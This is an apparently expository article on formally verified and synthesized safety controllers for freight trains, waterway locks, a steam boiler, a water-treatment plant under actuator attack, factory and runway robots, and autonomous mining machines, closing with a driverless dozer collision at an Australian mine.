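A long freight train does not brake at a constant rate. Its air brakes work through a pressure change that travels along the brake pipe, so the force builds up gradually. Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer (2022), in *Verified Train Controllers for the Federal Railroad Administration Train Kinematics Model*, designed and verified controllers for a more detailed model from the US railway regulator, which also funded the work. The train's mass times its acceleration equals the pull of the locomotive minus four other forces:

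- the brake force, which starts at some initial value and rises steadily until it reaches a maximum;
- the force due to the gradient, which pushes the train forward on a descent;
- the resistance of curves;
- air and rolling resistance, given by the Davis equation, which has terms that grow with speed and with its square.

According to Kabra and colleagues, earlier verified studies of train motion left out at least two of four effects: gradient, curvature, resistance and the slow build-up of braking force. An invented example illustrates how much these omissions can matter. A train runs at 20 m/s down a slope of 1 in 100, which adds about 0.1 m/s² to its acceleration. It can immediately brake at 0.2 m/s², and its air brakes add up to 0.3 m/s² more as they build up over 30 seconds.

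| What the controller assumes | Calculated stopping distance |
|---|---|
| Full air-brake force at once | 500 m |
| Gradual build-up, but level track | 555 m |
| Gradual build-up on the actual slope | 705 m |
| No air brakes at all | 2,000 m |

A controller that assumes full braking force is immediate would let this train run 205 metres past the end of its authority, and one that ignores the slope would let it run 150 metres past. Leaving the air brakes out of the calculation is safe, but makes the train brake almost 1.3 kilometres too early.

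In each cycle, the verified controller estimates how far the train would travel if it accelerated fully for one more cycle of length T and then braked to a stop. If the remaining track is longer than that distance, any command within the train's physical limits is safe. Otherwise, the train must brake. The reaction time is typically about a second, but many train controllers hold each decision for 10 seconds.

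The simplest estimate assumes the steepest slope on the railway throughout and ignores both resistance and air brakes. With mₛ for the acceleration due to that slope, it is

vT + (A + mₛ)T²/2 + (v + (A + mₛ)T)²/(2(b − mₛ))

where b is now only the immediate braking ability. Kabra and colleagues proved that a controller with this estimate never passes the end of its authority in the full model, and then tightened the estimate in stages, with a new proof each time.

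The first improvement uses the actual slope under the train. This is circular, because the slope at the end of the cycle depends on how far the train travels, which depends on its speed, which depends on the slope. The solution is to calculate the train's top speed on the steepest slope and use it to bound the distance it can travel. Suppose the example train is on a level stretch, can accelerate at 0.1 m/s² and has a 10-second cycle. It can reach at most 22 m/s, so it covers less than 220 metres. If the slope's effect can change by at most 0.01 m/s² per 100 metres, it will be at most 0.022 m/s² by the end of the cycle, whereas the simple estimate assumes 0.1. Repeating the calculation would tighten the bound further, but by less each time, and each repetition makes the proof longer.

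A second improvement includes the force of the air brakes as it builds up. The third includes resistance. The exact formula for the speed then contains a tangent, which would make the arithmetic undecidable, like the sines and cosines of the robot's arcs, so the controller uses a polynomial approximation. It does this only at speeds where the train could still accelerate, because at higher speeds the approximation might underestimate the stopping distance. At those speeds the controller goes back to the estimate from the first improvement, which leaves out the air brakes.

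All of this is meant to improve efficiency, since even the simplest version is safe in the model. Kabra and colleagues compared their controllers with existing braking algorithms in simulations of several trains and routes. They describe the verified controllers as stepping in only where the train would otherwise risk passing its authority. In *Designing a Verified Train Protection System* (2023), Kabra reports that the train did not overshoot in any scenario they checked. The proof already rules out overshoot in the model, so the simulations are more useful for testing how much track the controller wastes.

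Kabra and colleagues note that engineers have verified the discrete parts of train control at industrial scale. Work on verifying motion is less mature. A verified conversion tool can turn a proved controller into running code, but Kabra still describes gaps between this research and what industry would find useful.

### Computing a control envelope as a game

The freight controller, like the robot's, is a control envelope. One railroad can use the freedom it leaves to save fuel and another to save time, and the same proof covers both. In *CESAR*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023) observe that engineers are good at listing a machine's possible actions and its equations, but working out the conditions under which each action is safe takes much more insight. Their algorithm, also called CESAR, fills in these conditions. An envelope with no safe states would satisfy any safety rule, so the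 aim is to find the most permissive envelope that is still safe.

CESAR treats the problem as a game between the controller, which tries to keep the rule, and the environment, which tries to break it. Differential game logic adds a second player to the logic used in the earlier proofs. In a small example, the controller sets the speed v of a point x to 1 or −1, and the environment then chooses how long the point moves. The controller wins if x is not zero at the end. It can win from every position except zero, by moving the point away from zero.

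For a train, the controller chooses in each round between accelerating at A and braking at B, and the environment chooses how long the motion lasts, up to the maximum T. The game can go on for any number of rounds, so CESAR can't simply calculate its way to the end. It replaces the game with one that is harder for the controller, who must now pick a single action and keep to it for ever. If the controller can win the harder game from some state, it can also win the original from there. For the train the best single action is braking, and it succeeds exactly when

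e − p > v²/(2B)

CESAR then works out which actions keep the train in this set for one more cycle. Braking always does. Accelerating does if

e − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)

This is Platzer and Quesel's constraint on the braking point for the case where the train has to stop. CESAR found it in 14 seconds, and KeYmaera X took another 9 seconds to check it.

Keeping to one action is sometimes not enough, so CESAR also tries strategies with a limited number of switches between actions. In another test problem, a robot in an L-shaped corridor can only move left or down. On the horizontal stretch it must go left and then turn down at the corner, because continuing left would take it into a dead end. Allowing one switch makes the horizontal stretch safe as well, provided that the robot can't cross the whole width of the corridor between two decisions. CESAR can't handle a car that has to circle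 a race track at constant speed, because the car would need to keep switching for ever.

CESAR solved all eight of its test problems in under a minute each, and KeYmaera X confirmed every solution. Six of the envelopes are as permissive as possible, although the researchers did the calculations for this by hand. The other two problems have equations of motion without a convenient solution, so CESAR had to approximate. Larger problems are harder because the computation needed for real arithmetic can grow doubly exponentially here too.

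### Hybrid games beyond the fixed loop

CESAR handles only loops in which the controller acts at regular intervals and has to avoid harm. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to games in which the controller may also have to reach a goal, face an opponent who moves between its actions, or decide when to intervene. The method works backwards through the game and attaches to each point a condition under which the controller can still win.

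One example is small enough to solve by hand. A point has position x and speed v, and the controller has to keep x above zero. In each round, the controller can either add a third number, a, to v any number of times, including zero, or subtract 1 from v and choose a new value for a. The environment then chooses how long the point moves at speed v and whether to play another round.

1. Begin with the motion. The environment can wait indefinitely, so any negative speed will eventually take the point below zero. Just before the motion, the controller needs x > 0 and v ≥ 0.
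2. Subtracting 1 must leave v at zero or more, so this option is safe only if x > 0 and v ≥ 1.
3. Adding can bring v to zero or more if v is already there or if a is positive. This option is safe if x > 0 and either v ≥ 0 or a > 0.
4. At the start of the round, the controller needs at least one safe option. The condition for adding covers every case in which subtracting is safe, so it is also the condition for the whole round.
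5. After the motion, x > 0 and v ≥ 0 still hold. These satisfy the condition for the next round, so the controller can go on for ever.

If v is −3 and a is 2, for instance, the controller must add at least twice. If v is 0.5, it must not subtract. The controller could choose a large a and correct the speed in the next round, but the environment can prolong the motion until the point has passed zero.

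A game also has to rule out wins that no real machine could achieve. In one version of the train problem, the controller chooses when to interrupt the motion, so it could "win" by interrupting infinitely often in a finite time, and the train would never get near the end of its authority. Kabra and colleagues prevent this by requiring at least one unit of time to pass in each round.

Their program solved five new problems, each in 21 to 233 seconds. The problems include this train, a surgical robot that must keep its tool within set planes, and a car following another car that may brake suddenly. Neither CESAR nor NYCS, an older tool for hybrid games, could solve any of the five. The new program also solved CESAR's eight problems in about the same time as CESAR.

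It did worse on 25 randomly generated problems in which a quadcopter flies forward, can go up or down, and has to reach a target zone without hitting an obstacle. It solved 17 of them and ran out of time on the other 8, with a limit of 20 minutes. NYCS solved all 25, and CESAR none. NYCS is designed for this class of problem but needs a number for every parameter, whereas the new program can leave the braking rate or the delay as a symbol. (Numerical methods that compute reachable sets on a grid, as for aircraft, have the same difficulty with symbols.)

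Kabra and colleagues chose examples with simple physics to keep the algebra manageable. The trains in both synthesis papers brake at a constant rate. For the freight model, people had to design the conditions by hand, and one part of the air-brake proof needed an invariant of 14 formulas.

### What can still go wrong on the track

The safety rule in these models covers only the end of the authority, not people or objects on the track before it. Platzer and Quesel treat a gate as another reason for the radio block controller to refuse an extension, and they assume that the gates work and that each train correctly calculates the position of its rear end. If a car stalls on a level crossing within a train's existing authority, the radio block controller can send an emergency message and the train will brake. But no theorem guarantees that it will stop before reaching the car, and at 50 m/s it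 needs at least 2.5 kilometres to stop. Fences and gates make this situation rarer and are also the main protection against trespassers.

Poor grip between wheel and rail reduces the braking rate b. If b falls from 0.5 to 0.25 m/s², the example train needs 5 kilometres to stop. The proof leaves b as a symbol, so a railway can enter a lower value in bad weather and the guarantee still applies, but trains then have to run more slowly or further apart. The guarantee fails if the rails are so slippery that the actual braking rate is lower than the value entered.

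Neither model covers a train that loses its brakes on a descent, because the ETCS model requires b to be positive and the freight model requires the immediate braking ability to exceed the pull of the steepest slope. The freight model also returns the air brakes to their starting state whenever the train drives freely and has them build up at the same rate each time, so it can't represent brakes that have lost pressure through repeated use.

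Both models also restrict the speed to zero or more, which excludes rolling backwards. A train that stops on an uphill slope and then rolls back could hit the train behind it, and the proofs don't cover whether a stopped train will stay in place.

Errors in the track data affect some of the freight controllers more than others. The simplest one uses only the steepest gradient on the railway, so a mistake about a particular hill does no harm as long as the hill is no steeper than that. The more efficient ones read the slope at the train's current position from a map, which the model also uses for the physics. If the map shows level track where the line descends, these controllers may brake too late. To get the shorter stopping distances, a railway therefore has to keep its map correct.

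## A waterway lock whose supervisor is computed from its rules

A waterway lock has simpler physics than a train with its complicated brakes, but it has dozens of parts, and the main danger is that they move in the wrong order. A lock raises or lowers vessels between two stretches of water at different heights. A vessel enters a chamber, the gates close behind it, valves let water in or out until the chamber is level with the water ahead, and the gates ahead open. If a gate opens too early, or both ends are open at once, water rushes through the chamber.

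Control software for such installations sometimes goes wrong. Fokkink's *Formal Stuff can be Surprisingly Useful* reproduces a 2019 news report about the bridges and locks on the Afsluitdijk, a long Dutch sea dam. Rijkswaterstaat, the national agency for main roads and waterways, had replaced the controls in 2016 and found the new ones unreliable because of software faults. There were no accidents, which a regional broadcaster attributed to alert bridge and lock keepers.

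Rijkswaterstaat also funds research at Eindhoven University of Technology on computing such software instead of writing it by hand. Engineers write a plant model, which describes what the lock's parts can do, and a requirement model, which describes what they are allowed to do. An algorithm uses both models to produce a supervisor, a discrete controller that reads the sensors and determines which commands to let through. Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham published the underlying theory, supervisory control, in 1987.

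### The algorithm on a small lock

The plant model consists of automata, each with a few states and the events that move it between them. The supervisor can prevent controllable events, such as a command to open a gate, but not uncontrollable ones, such as a sensor switching on or an operator pressing a button. A tool combines the automata into one that has a state for every combination of their states. If several automata share an event, it happens in all of them together or not at all. Engineers also mark some states as resting points, usually the end of a work cycle, and the supervisor must always leave a way to reach one of them.

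An invented lock is small enough to work through by hand. Its upper and lower gates can each be open or shut. Its valves have three settings (shut, filling and draining), and the water in the chamber is low, high or in between. This gives 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36 states. Gate and valve commands are controllable. The movement of the water is not: it may rise whenever the valves are filling and fall whenever they are draining. The lock is at rest when both gates and the valves are shut, and it starts at rest with low water. It has three rules:

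1. The upper gate may be open only at high water, and the lower gate only at low water.
2. The valves may change their setting only while both gates are shut.
3. A gate may close only while the valves are shut.

Rule 1 excludes 21 of the 36 states. Of the 15 that remain, 9 have both gates shut, 3 have the upper gate open at high water, and 3 have the lower gate open at low water.

The algorithm then looks for states from which trouble is unavoidable. Suppose the upper gate is open at high water while the valves are draining. This state breaks no rule, and the lock could get into it if the gate opened just after draining began. But the water may now fall, which would break rule 1, and the supervisor can't stop it. The algorithm removes this state and its mirror image, in which the lower gate is open at low water while the valves are filling. (The model is cautious here, because the canal would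 partly refill the chamber through a wide-open gate.)

Now suppose the upper gate is open at high water and the valves are still filling. The water can't rise any further, so rule 1 won't be broken. But rule 2 forbids shutting the valves while the gate is open, and rule 3 forbids closing the gate while the valves are open, so the lock is stuck. Each rule looks sensible on its own, so someone reviewing them one at a time could easily miss the problem. The algorithm also removes this state and its mirror image, which leaves 11 states.

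Each removal can create new traps, so the algorithm checks the remaining states again. Here it finds none and stops. If the model gave each gate an extra "opening" state, from which the gate reaches "open" by itself, the algorithm would need another round to remove the states in which an opening gate leads to a trap. Fokkink describes such repeated removal as the general case. If the algorithm removes the starting state, no supervisor can satisfy the rules.

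The finished supervisor lets a gate open only while the valves are shut, although nobody wrote that condition down. Otherwise the operator may do anything the three rules allow, including pointless things such as draining an empty chamber. Such a supervisor is minimally restrictive, meaning that it blocks a command only if the command would break a rule or lead to a state from which a violation or a dead end is unavoidable. This makes it the discrete counterpart of a control envelope.

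The same kind of backward removal produced the cart's safe set, but the lock has a finite number of states, so the procedure always ends. The check for dead ends is also new, and it provides a weak form of liveness. The lock can always return to rest, but it does so only if somebody gives the commands.

### Real locks and bridges

The plant in *Supervisory Control Synthesis for a Waterway Lock*, by Reijnen, Goorden and colleagues, is Lock III in Tilburg, which operators run from a remote control centre using cameras. It has four gates, four valve systems, eight traffic lights, two sensors that detect equal water levels and 25 operator buttons. One of its rules is that a gate may not open if the water levels on its two sides differ, or if a gate or valve at the other end is not closed. The rule depends on the motors as well as the sensors, so a gate whose sensor still reads "closed" counts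 as not closed once its motor has started to open it.

A second study, *Modeling for Supervisor Synthesis* by Reijnen, Goorden and colleagues, covers the Algera complex near Rotterdam, where a lock lies under a movable road bridge. Its supervisor controls 80 actuators using 96 sensors and 63 operator commands.

| | Plant states | Requirements | Supervisor states | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
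| Lock III, Tilburg | 6.0 × 10³² | 234 | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | a few seconds |
| Algera lock | 1.2 × 10³⁴ | 306 | 1.1 × 10²² | 2 s |
| Algera bridge | 1.9 × 10²³ | 155 | 4.2 × 10¹² | 114 s |
| Algera lock and bridge | 2.3 × 10⁵⁷ | 491 | 4.5 × 10³⁴ | 2,080 s |

The tool stores whole sets of states as binary decision diagrams, compact networks of yes-or-no questions, and computes with those, because no computer could list 10⁵⁷ states one by one. The number of states is therefore a poor guide to how long the computation takes. The Algera bridge has far fewer states than the lock, but its computation took 57 times as long.

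At Algera, Reijnen and colleagues found that the algorithm added conditions only on opening gates and closing valves. These all came from one rule, that a gate's valves must be open whenever the gate is not closed. The engineers had in effect written most of the supervisor themselves, as conditions on individual commands. They mainly gained the assurance that 491 conditions fit together without a dead end.

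The tool can also turn a supervisor into code for a programmable logic controller (PLC), the standard industrial control computer. For Tilburg it generated about 12,000 lines. The lock was still under construction, so Reijnen and colleagues tested a reduced version of 4,900 lines on a simplified set-up, with a software PLC, 14 buttons and a lock drawn on a display, and saw no anomalies. This is good evidence that the translation into code works, but it doesn't show how real gates and sensors behave. Some installations use safety PLCs, which add internal checks for hardware faults. Fokkink names the Oisterwijksebaan, a revolving bridge, as a project with safety PLCs and links to a video of it in operation. He also lists safety PLCs among the reasons models grow to as many as 10¹⁰⁰ states, at which point the computation runs out of memory.

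One remedy is to compute many small supervisors instead of a single large one. For Tilburg this reduced the state count from 6.0 × 10²⁴ to 7.7 million, spread over 34 supervisors. To find a good division, the researchers use a matrix showing which components appear together in a rule. The matrix also helped them find mistakes. The Tilburg lock has several stop buttons that should have similar connections, but "stop3" had far fewer than the others because somebody had typed "stop4" in several places where "stop3" belonged. In other models, an empty row or column pointed to wrongly formulated requirements, and unconnected groups of components pointed to missing ones.

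Synthesis could not have found the typing error by itself, because it produces a supervisor that enforces the rules as written, even if one is wrong. Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues say in *The Impact of Requirement Splitting on the Efficiency of Supervisory Control Synthesis* that obtaining correct and useful models of industrial size remains a challenge.

According to IO+'s *Synthesis-Based Engineering for bridge and lock renovations* (2025), Rijkswaterstaat is ready to use the method as standard when it renovates movable bridges and locks. The agency intends to use it to work out the control requirements before they go into the tender documents. Outside companies still implement the control software, so the agency's immediate gain is a better specification, and the code that runs may not come from the synthesis tool.

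### When "on" and "off" are enough

The synthesis models for Tilburg and Algera contain no water heights. At Algera, three sensors measure the water height, and the model reduces their readings to two on-off signals for "equal water", each on when two heights differ by no more than a set margin. This is enough because the rule depends only on whether the water is level, and because nothing gets worse while the supervisor waits. A lock with everything shut can stay that way for an hour, and how fast the chamber fills only affects how long the vessel waits.

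The simplification is less convincing for parts that are already moving. The Tilburg gates slow down for their last few degrees so that they don't hit the wall at full speed. The discrete model includes the sensor signal that triggers the change, but not how far the gate travels before it slows. At the Algera bridge, the first barriers may not close until 15 seconds after the stop signs come on, and the model records only that a timer has finished. Whether a lorry can stop in that time depends on its speed and brakes, and has to be checked separately.

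Neither plant model includes the vessels. Once the traffic lights are red, the rules allow the Tilburg gates to close even if a boat is lying between them, and the operator has to notice the boat on camera.

A plant model can also include events that can't physically happen. The safety rules still hold, since the supervisor then guards against more than it needs to. But these events can undermine the guarantee against dead ends, because the only way out of a state may be an event that never happens. Reijnen and colleagues therefore add physical relations to their models, for instance that a tank's sensor can report a rising level only while the pump is running. To test the supervisor, both Dutch studies also add the missing physics and simulate it with moving water and gates.

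### A boiler that won't wait

*Control Synthesis for a Class of Hybrid Systems* (Heymann, Lin and Meyer, 1997) extends the ideas of supervisory control to continuous quantities. Its main example is a steam boiler, where waiting is dangerous. Steam leaves the boiler at an unpredictable rate of up to 6 litres per second. Two pumps can each supply 4 litres per second, but the water arrives only five seconds after a pump is switched on. The controller reads the level and switches pumps once every five seconds, and it must keep the level between 5 and 220 litres.

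A supervisor that only blocks commands would fail here, because a boiler with its pumps off can run dry without any command. The controller must also force commands early enough to prevent this.

Heymann and colleagues model the boiler as a set of hybrid machines, closely related to hybrid automata, with known minimum and maximum rates of change. A configuration is a combination of modes, one for each machine, and the safety rule is a list of forbidden configurations. The algorithm splits each configuration and keeps the part from which the controller can still prevent a violation. For example, the configuration "both pumps off, level normal" is harmless at 150 litres, but at 20 litres it is too late to prevent a violation.

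Up to 30 litres can leave before the next decision when both pumps are off, so after its first round the algorithm requires more than 35 litres at the start of the interval. This is too little, because a pump started at the next decision takes another five seconds to deliver, and another 30 litres may leave in that time. By the third round, the requirement is 65 litres.

The resulting controller acts only when the level is near its limits. If both pumps are off, it starts one at or below 65 litres and both at or below 45. If both are running, it stops one above 180 litres and both above 200. Between these thresholds, as inside the robot's control envelope, any other program may control the pumps. Heymann and colleagues prove that their controller is safe and minimally restrictive, provided that the algorithm finishes and the controlled system can't enter a loop of instantaneous switches.

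Neither condition holds automatically. Heymann, Lin and Meyer state in *Synthesis and Viability of Minimally Interventive Legal Controllers for Hybrid Systems* that the existence of a safe controller is undecidable in general, so the algorithm may never stop. Most of the paper's new material is about switching.

### Infinitely many switches in finite time

A system with two tanks and one hose is an example of what can go wrong. Each tank loses 2 litres per second and must not fall below a minimum level. The hose supplies 3 litres per second to one tank at a time, and the controller moves it to the other tank whenever that tank reaches its minimum.

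Suppose the hose starts in the first tank, which is at its minimum, while the second is 4 litres above its own. After 2 seconds the second tank reaches its minimum and the hose moves there. By then the first tank has gained 2 litres, which last 1 second. The next interval is half a second, then a quarter, and so on. The intervals add up to 4 seconds, so the controller has to switch infinitely often within that time.

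In the model, no tank ever falls below its minimum, because every switch comes just in time and the run never gets past the fourth second. A real valve can't switch that fast, and the tanks together lose a litre per second more than they receive, so one is certain to fall below its minimum. A synthesis algorithm that only checks whether a safe switch is available at each moment would accept this controller.

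Control theorists call such behaviour Zeno, after the philosopher's paradoxes of motion. Heymann and colleagues show that their synthesized controller is safe and minimally restrictive if the controlled system is not Zeno, but note that checking whether it is Zeno is computationally hard. Engineers can avoid the problem by building in a minimum time between switches, as Kabra and colleagues did for one of their trains. The boiler's five-second cycle has the same effect. With a minimum time, synthesis correctly finds no safe controller for the two tanks.

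### An attacker inside the plant

All the models so far assume that motors, valves and pumps do what the controller tells them. Fencing the site does not guarantee this, because attackers have broken into the control systems of power grids, a steel mill and a water utility. Castellanos, Maghenem and colleagues examined how much of a safety proof still holds when an attacker controls part of the plant in *Provable Adversarial Safety in Cyber-Physical Systems*. They studied SWaT, a working water-treatment plant built for security research.

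In the model, water passes through three tanks in series, each with an inlet valve and an outlet pump, and every level has to stay within limits. The attacker controls one valve or pump and can send it any sequence of commands. The proofs use a barrier function, a formula over the plant's state that is positive in every unsafe state and zero or negative at the start. For a single tank, (level − minimum) × (level − maximum) is one such formula. The tank stays safe if no action by the attacker can raise the value above zero. The full proofs use wider limits, because a valve takes time to open or close and the level overshoots in the meantime.

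The original plant is provably safe without an attack, but not when one pump is compromised. If the attacker keeps the first pump off, the second tank gets no water while its own pump continues to empty it. Castellanos and colleagues tried this on the real plant, and the level fell below the unsafe limit of 750 millimetres. They then changed the PLC programs so that the second and third pumps stop when the tank they draw from reaches its minimum. With these changes, they proved the plant safe against an attacker who controls any one of the three pumps or the second or third inlet valve. When they repeated the pump attacks on the real plant, the tanks stayed out of the unsafe range.

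The proof still assumes that the attacker has not compromised the level sensors or the PLC programs. If two or more actuators are compromised, the plant is unsafe whatever the programs do. Modelling a plant of this size and proving it safe took several months, and the researchers consider the approach practical for systems with roughly 20 to 50 sensors and actuators.

Keeping the plant safe under attack can also mean that it stops working. If the first pump stays off, the second tank falls to its minimum level and the second pump stops. The same then happens to the third tank and pump, and the plant no longer delivers water.

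In supervisory control terms, an attacker who takes over an actuator makes its events uncontrollable. If this happens to the lower gate of the invented lock, the gate may open at any moment, so the algorithm has to remove every state in which the water is not low. It also has to rule out filling, which would raise the water, and draining, because the gate might close while the valves are open. Two of the 36 states remain. In both, the chamber stays at low water with the upper gate and the valves shut, and no vessel can get through.

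A real lock may do better than this model, because unequal water levels press its gates shut and would probably resist the attacker's motor. The treatment plant has no such physical protection at its first inlet valve. If an attacker holds that valve open, water comes in faster than the first pump can remove it. Castellanos and colleagues conclude that no change to the programs can solve this and that the plant would need a physical redesign to match the inflow to the pump's capacity.

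## Working machines on enclosed sites: where the safety rules come from

Someone had to identify the Tilburg lock's requirements before an algorithm could enforce them. For mobile machines in factories, mines and quarries, engineers usually get the safety rules from a hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a machine could hurt someone.

### From a hazard to a formula

SMOF (Safety Monitoring Framework) is a method for turning the results of a hazard analysis into formal rules for a runtime monitor. The monitor is a program that watches a robot independently of its main control software and intervenes when danger is close. LAAS-CNRS, a public research laboratory in Toulouse, developed SMOF for robots that share their workspace with people. According to LAAS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, engineers typically choose such rules case by case, and existing monitors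 can intervene in only a few ways, such as cutting the power permanently.

Masson (2019), in *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems*, describes the method and applies it to two industrial robots. One is a factory robot from the German company Kuka, which has an arm on a mobile platform and carries objects around a workspace that it shares with people. The hazard analysis starts from diagrams of the robot's tasks. Analysts go through the steps one by one and ask, for example, what would happen if a step came too late or not at all. They then rewrite the hazards as conditions on quantities that the monitor can observe. One of the Kuka robot's rules is that the arm must not be extended while the platform moves at or above a certain speed:

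not (speed ≥ limit and arm extended)

Masson calls this a "safety invariant". It corresponds to the cart's rule d ≥ 0, not to the stronger condition that the cart's proof needed. The analysis of the Kuka robot led to 13 such rules, and the monitor could handle seven of them. Engineers have to deal with the other six another way, for instance by changing the robot or the workplace.

The monitor must act before a rule is broken, so SMOF adds a margin. Suppose the speed limit is 0.5 m/s, the platform can accelerate at 1 m/s², and up to 0.1 seconds pass before the brakes take effect. The speed can rise by 0.1 m/s in that time, so the monitor has to brake as soon as the speed reaches 0.4 m/s. The ground robot's test also allows for reaction delay.

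### The arm and the platform

With the margin included, the speed has three possible values and the arm has two, which gives six states:

| | Slow | In the margin | At or above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm folded | safe | warning | warning |
| Arm extended | safe | warning | catastrophic |

A warning state is one from which the robot could enter the catastrophic state in a single step. The engineers list the interventions the monitor can make, with the conditions each one needs and its effect. SMOF then tries different ways of assigning interventions to warning states. It checks these assignments with NuSMV, a model checker (a program that examines every state a finite model can reach). Like the boiler's controller, this monitor can force an action, such as braking.

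In the first version of the Kuka model, the monitor could only apply the brakes, which work in time only if they come on as soon as the speed enters the margin. If the platform is already above the limit with its arm folded, the arm can extend before the platform has slowed down. The monitor would therefore have to keep the platform from exceeding the limit even with the arm folded.

SMOF rejects this solution because the monitor must also be permissive, meaning that it must leave the robot able to do its work. By default, every state that isn't catastrophic must remain reachable from every other such state. In temporal logic this is AG(EF state), where AG means "at every point of every run" and EF means "some continuation leads to".

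The engineers then added a lock that keeps a folded arm from extending. With both interventions available, SMOF finds exactly one strategy. If the arm is extended and the speed enters the margin, the monitor brakes. If the arm is folded and the speed is in the margin or higher, the monitor locks the arm. The robot can still drive fast and can use its arm once it has slowed down.

The six-state model contains no differential equations, so its results are valid only if the engineers have calculated the margin correctly. If someone fits a stronger motor without enlarging the margin, the same strategy will still pass the NuSMV check. The model also treats the arm lock as instantaneous, but a real arm needs some distance to stop, so the sensor has to report "extended" a little early.

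An extra intervention costs money, because the monitor needs a reliable actuator or piece of software. Masson points out that the robot may not need to drive above the limit. If it doesn't, the engineers can relax the permissiveness requirement, and the brakes alone are enough.

### When the search finds no solution

A second Kuka rule forbids the robot to tilt a box beyond a set angle while holding it, because the boxes have open tops and parts could fall out. At first the monitor could only stop the arm from rotating, and SMOF found no safe strategy because the gripper might already be tilted too far when it picked up a box.

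The engineers considered two solutions. One was to exempt the storage area from the rule, because the industrial partner said that parts dropped there would fall from a low height and do little harm. The other was to let the monitor lock the gripper, which made the original rule enforceable. The first solution needs one fewer actuator, but it makes safety depend on how people use the storage area.

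Masson's other robot, a prototype from the French company Sterela, measures the brightness of airport runway lights at night. It must not collide with obstacles, but it must drive right up to the lamps. The engineers needed new sensor information to distinguish low obstacles from high ones, and a new intervention to restrict movement towards the lamps. The model had too many states for SMOF to search, so they wrote a strategy by hand and verified it with the model checker.

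The monitor could achieve only a weaker form of permissiveness for the rule that keeps the robot out of prohibited zones. The robot can reach every harmless state from its starting state, but it may be unable to resume normal work after the monitor has stopped it.

SMOF handles each rule separately, so the engineers also have to check that the strategies don't conflict. Masson gives the example of a car with one rule to brake when it is too close to the car in front, and another to speed up when the car behind is too close. The Sterela rules passed this check.

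Stopping is not always the safest response. Masson cites research which found that in most accidents between people and robots, the robot crushes someone against an object. If the robot simply shuts down, the person stays trapped.

### The conditions in a mine tunnel

In a mine, many hazards arise from interactions between machines, whose manufacturers may not know the site. In *Safe Integration of Autonomous Machines in Underground Mining Environments*, Castellanos-Ardila, Hansson and Punekkat propose a method for deriving safety requirements for the whole site. They illustrate it with a tunnel that driverless and manned machines share.

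The first step is to describe the operational design domain, using a checklist for underground mines. The tunnel is 5 kilometres long and 6 metres wide, with a single lane of mud and gravel for both directions. The machines are up to 3 metres wide and 11 metres long, and the driverless ones may drive at up to 30 km/h. The air can contain dust and smoke, and temperatures range from −5 to +20 degrees. Nobody may be on foot in the tunnel during operation. Two of the widest machines would fill the tunnel from wall to wall, so the design divides it into zones with meeting areas where machines can wait.

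This description gives suppliers something definite to build for. It also provides assumptions for the next step, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts draw a diagram of the commands and feedback that pass between people, software and machines. For each command, they ask whether danger could arise if it were missing, wrongly given, badly timed, or ended too soon or too late.

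In the tunnel, the main hazard is a manned machine in a zone where driverless machines are operating. If this happens, a central safety controller must stop all the driverless machines in the area and signal the drivers to stop. It must do the same if somebody presses a stop button or a machine's regular signal doesn't arrive on time. The controller continuously sends a "safe" signal, and the machines stop when they no longer receive it, so they also stop if the controller breaks down.

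The analysis led to 15 requirements. For example, the controller must give the stop command within t milliseconds, drivers must obey it, and nobody may restart the area until every driverless machine has confirmed that it has stopped.

### Entering the requirements in a hybrid model

Castellanos-Ardila and colleagues do not build a hybrid model, but their results could go into one:

| Condition | Role in the model | Possible form |
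|---|---|---|
| Driverless machines drive at up to 30 km/h | Plant data | 0 ≤ v ≤ 8.33 m/s |
| Nobody is on foot in the tunnel | Environment assumption | The only obstacles are rock and machines |
| Drivers obey the stop notification | Environment assumption | Each driver brakes within τ seconds |
| The stop command comes within t milliseconds | Condition on the controller | A clock starts at the trigger and may not pass t before the command |
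| Nobody restarts the area too early | Guard | Restart only if every driverless machine has reported a stop |

The study's main safety constraint is that manned and driverless machines must never be in the same zone. The emergency stop begins only after a machine has broken this constraint, so the constraint can't serve as the rule for the stop. One can still prove that the machines stop before they touch.

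A hypothetical example shows what this proof would require. A manned and a driverless machine approach each other at 30 km/h, and both can brake at 1.5 m/s². The stop signal comes 1 second after the manned machine enters, and its driver takes another 2 seconds to react. Measured from the moment of entry, the driverless machine needs 31 metres to stop and the manned one needs 48, so they must be at least 80 metres apart at that moment. If mud halves the braking rate, they need 126 metres.

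The same calculation can give the value of t, which Castellanos-Ardila and colleagues leave open. If the layout guarantees a gap of 100 metres, then on gravel up to 2.2 seconds may pass before the stop signal. In the mud, even an immediate signal would be too late, so the operator would have to lower the speed limit or lengthen the gap.

The study covers machines only while they are inside their operational design domain. Castellanos-Ardila and colleagues leave to later work what the safety controller should do when conditions fall outside that domain, for instance when smoke gets too thick for the sensors. They also still have to test the method on more cases.

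### How operators keep people and machines apart

ISO 17757, the international standard for autonomous earth-moving and mining machines, requires an "autonomous operating zone" with controlled access. Operators can mark its boundary with guards, chains and signs, or monitor it with laser beams and geofences (boundaries stored as coordinates). They can also track vehicles with positioning devices, impose speed limits and give workers remote stop buttons.

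These measures can't keep everyone out. The New South Wales Resources Regulator's guideline *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020) notes that people still enter these zones to inspect and repair machines, maintain roads and change shifts on manned vehicles. Four Australian incidents show how the assumptions behind a safety rule can fail.

On 27 May 2019, a driverless dozer at the Wilpinjong coal mine reversed into a manned excavator that it could not detect. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) describes two geofences around the area. The outer one gave an alarm when a vehicle with the right equipment crossed it, and the inner one stopped any dozer that tried to leave. Neither could have prevented the collision, because the excavator was already inside and was supposed to be there.

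The mine relied on a bank of loose earth to separate the excavator from the dozers, but there was no bank behind the strip where this dozer was working. The excavator had no collision avoidance system, and its positioning device was out of order. Its operator thought that all the dozers had moved to the other end of the site. The remote operator, who was responsible for three dozers, was dealing with a different one. The dozer pushed the excavator about 1.5 metres sideways and kept driving towards its programmed position. It stopped about 14 seconds after the first contact, when the control system detected that its tracks were slipping. The excavator operator was unhurt.

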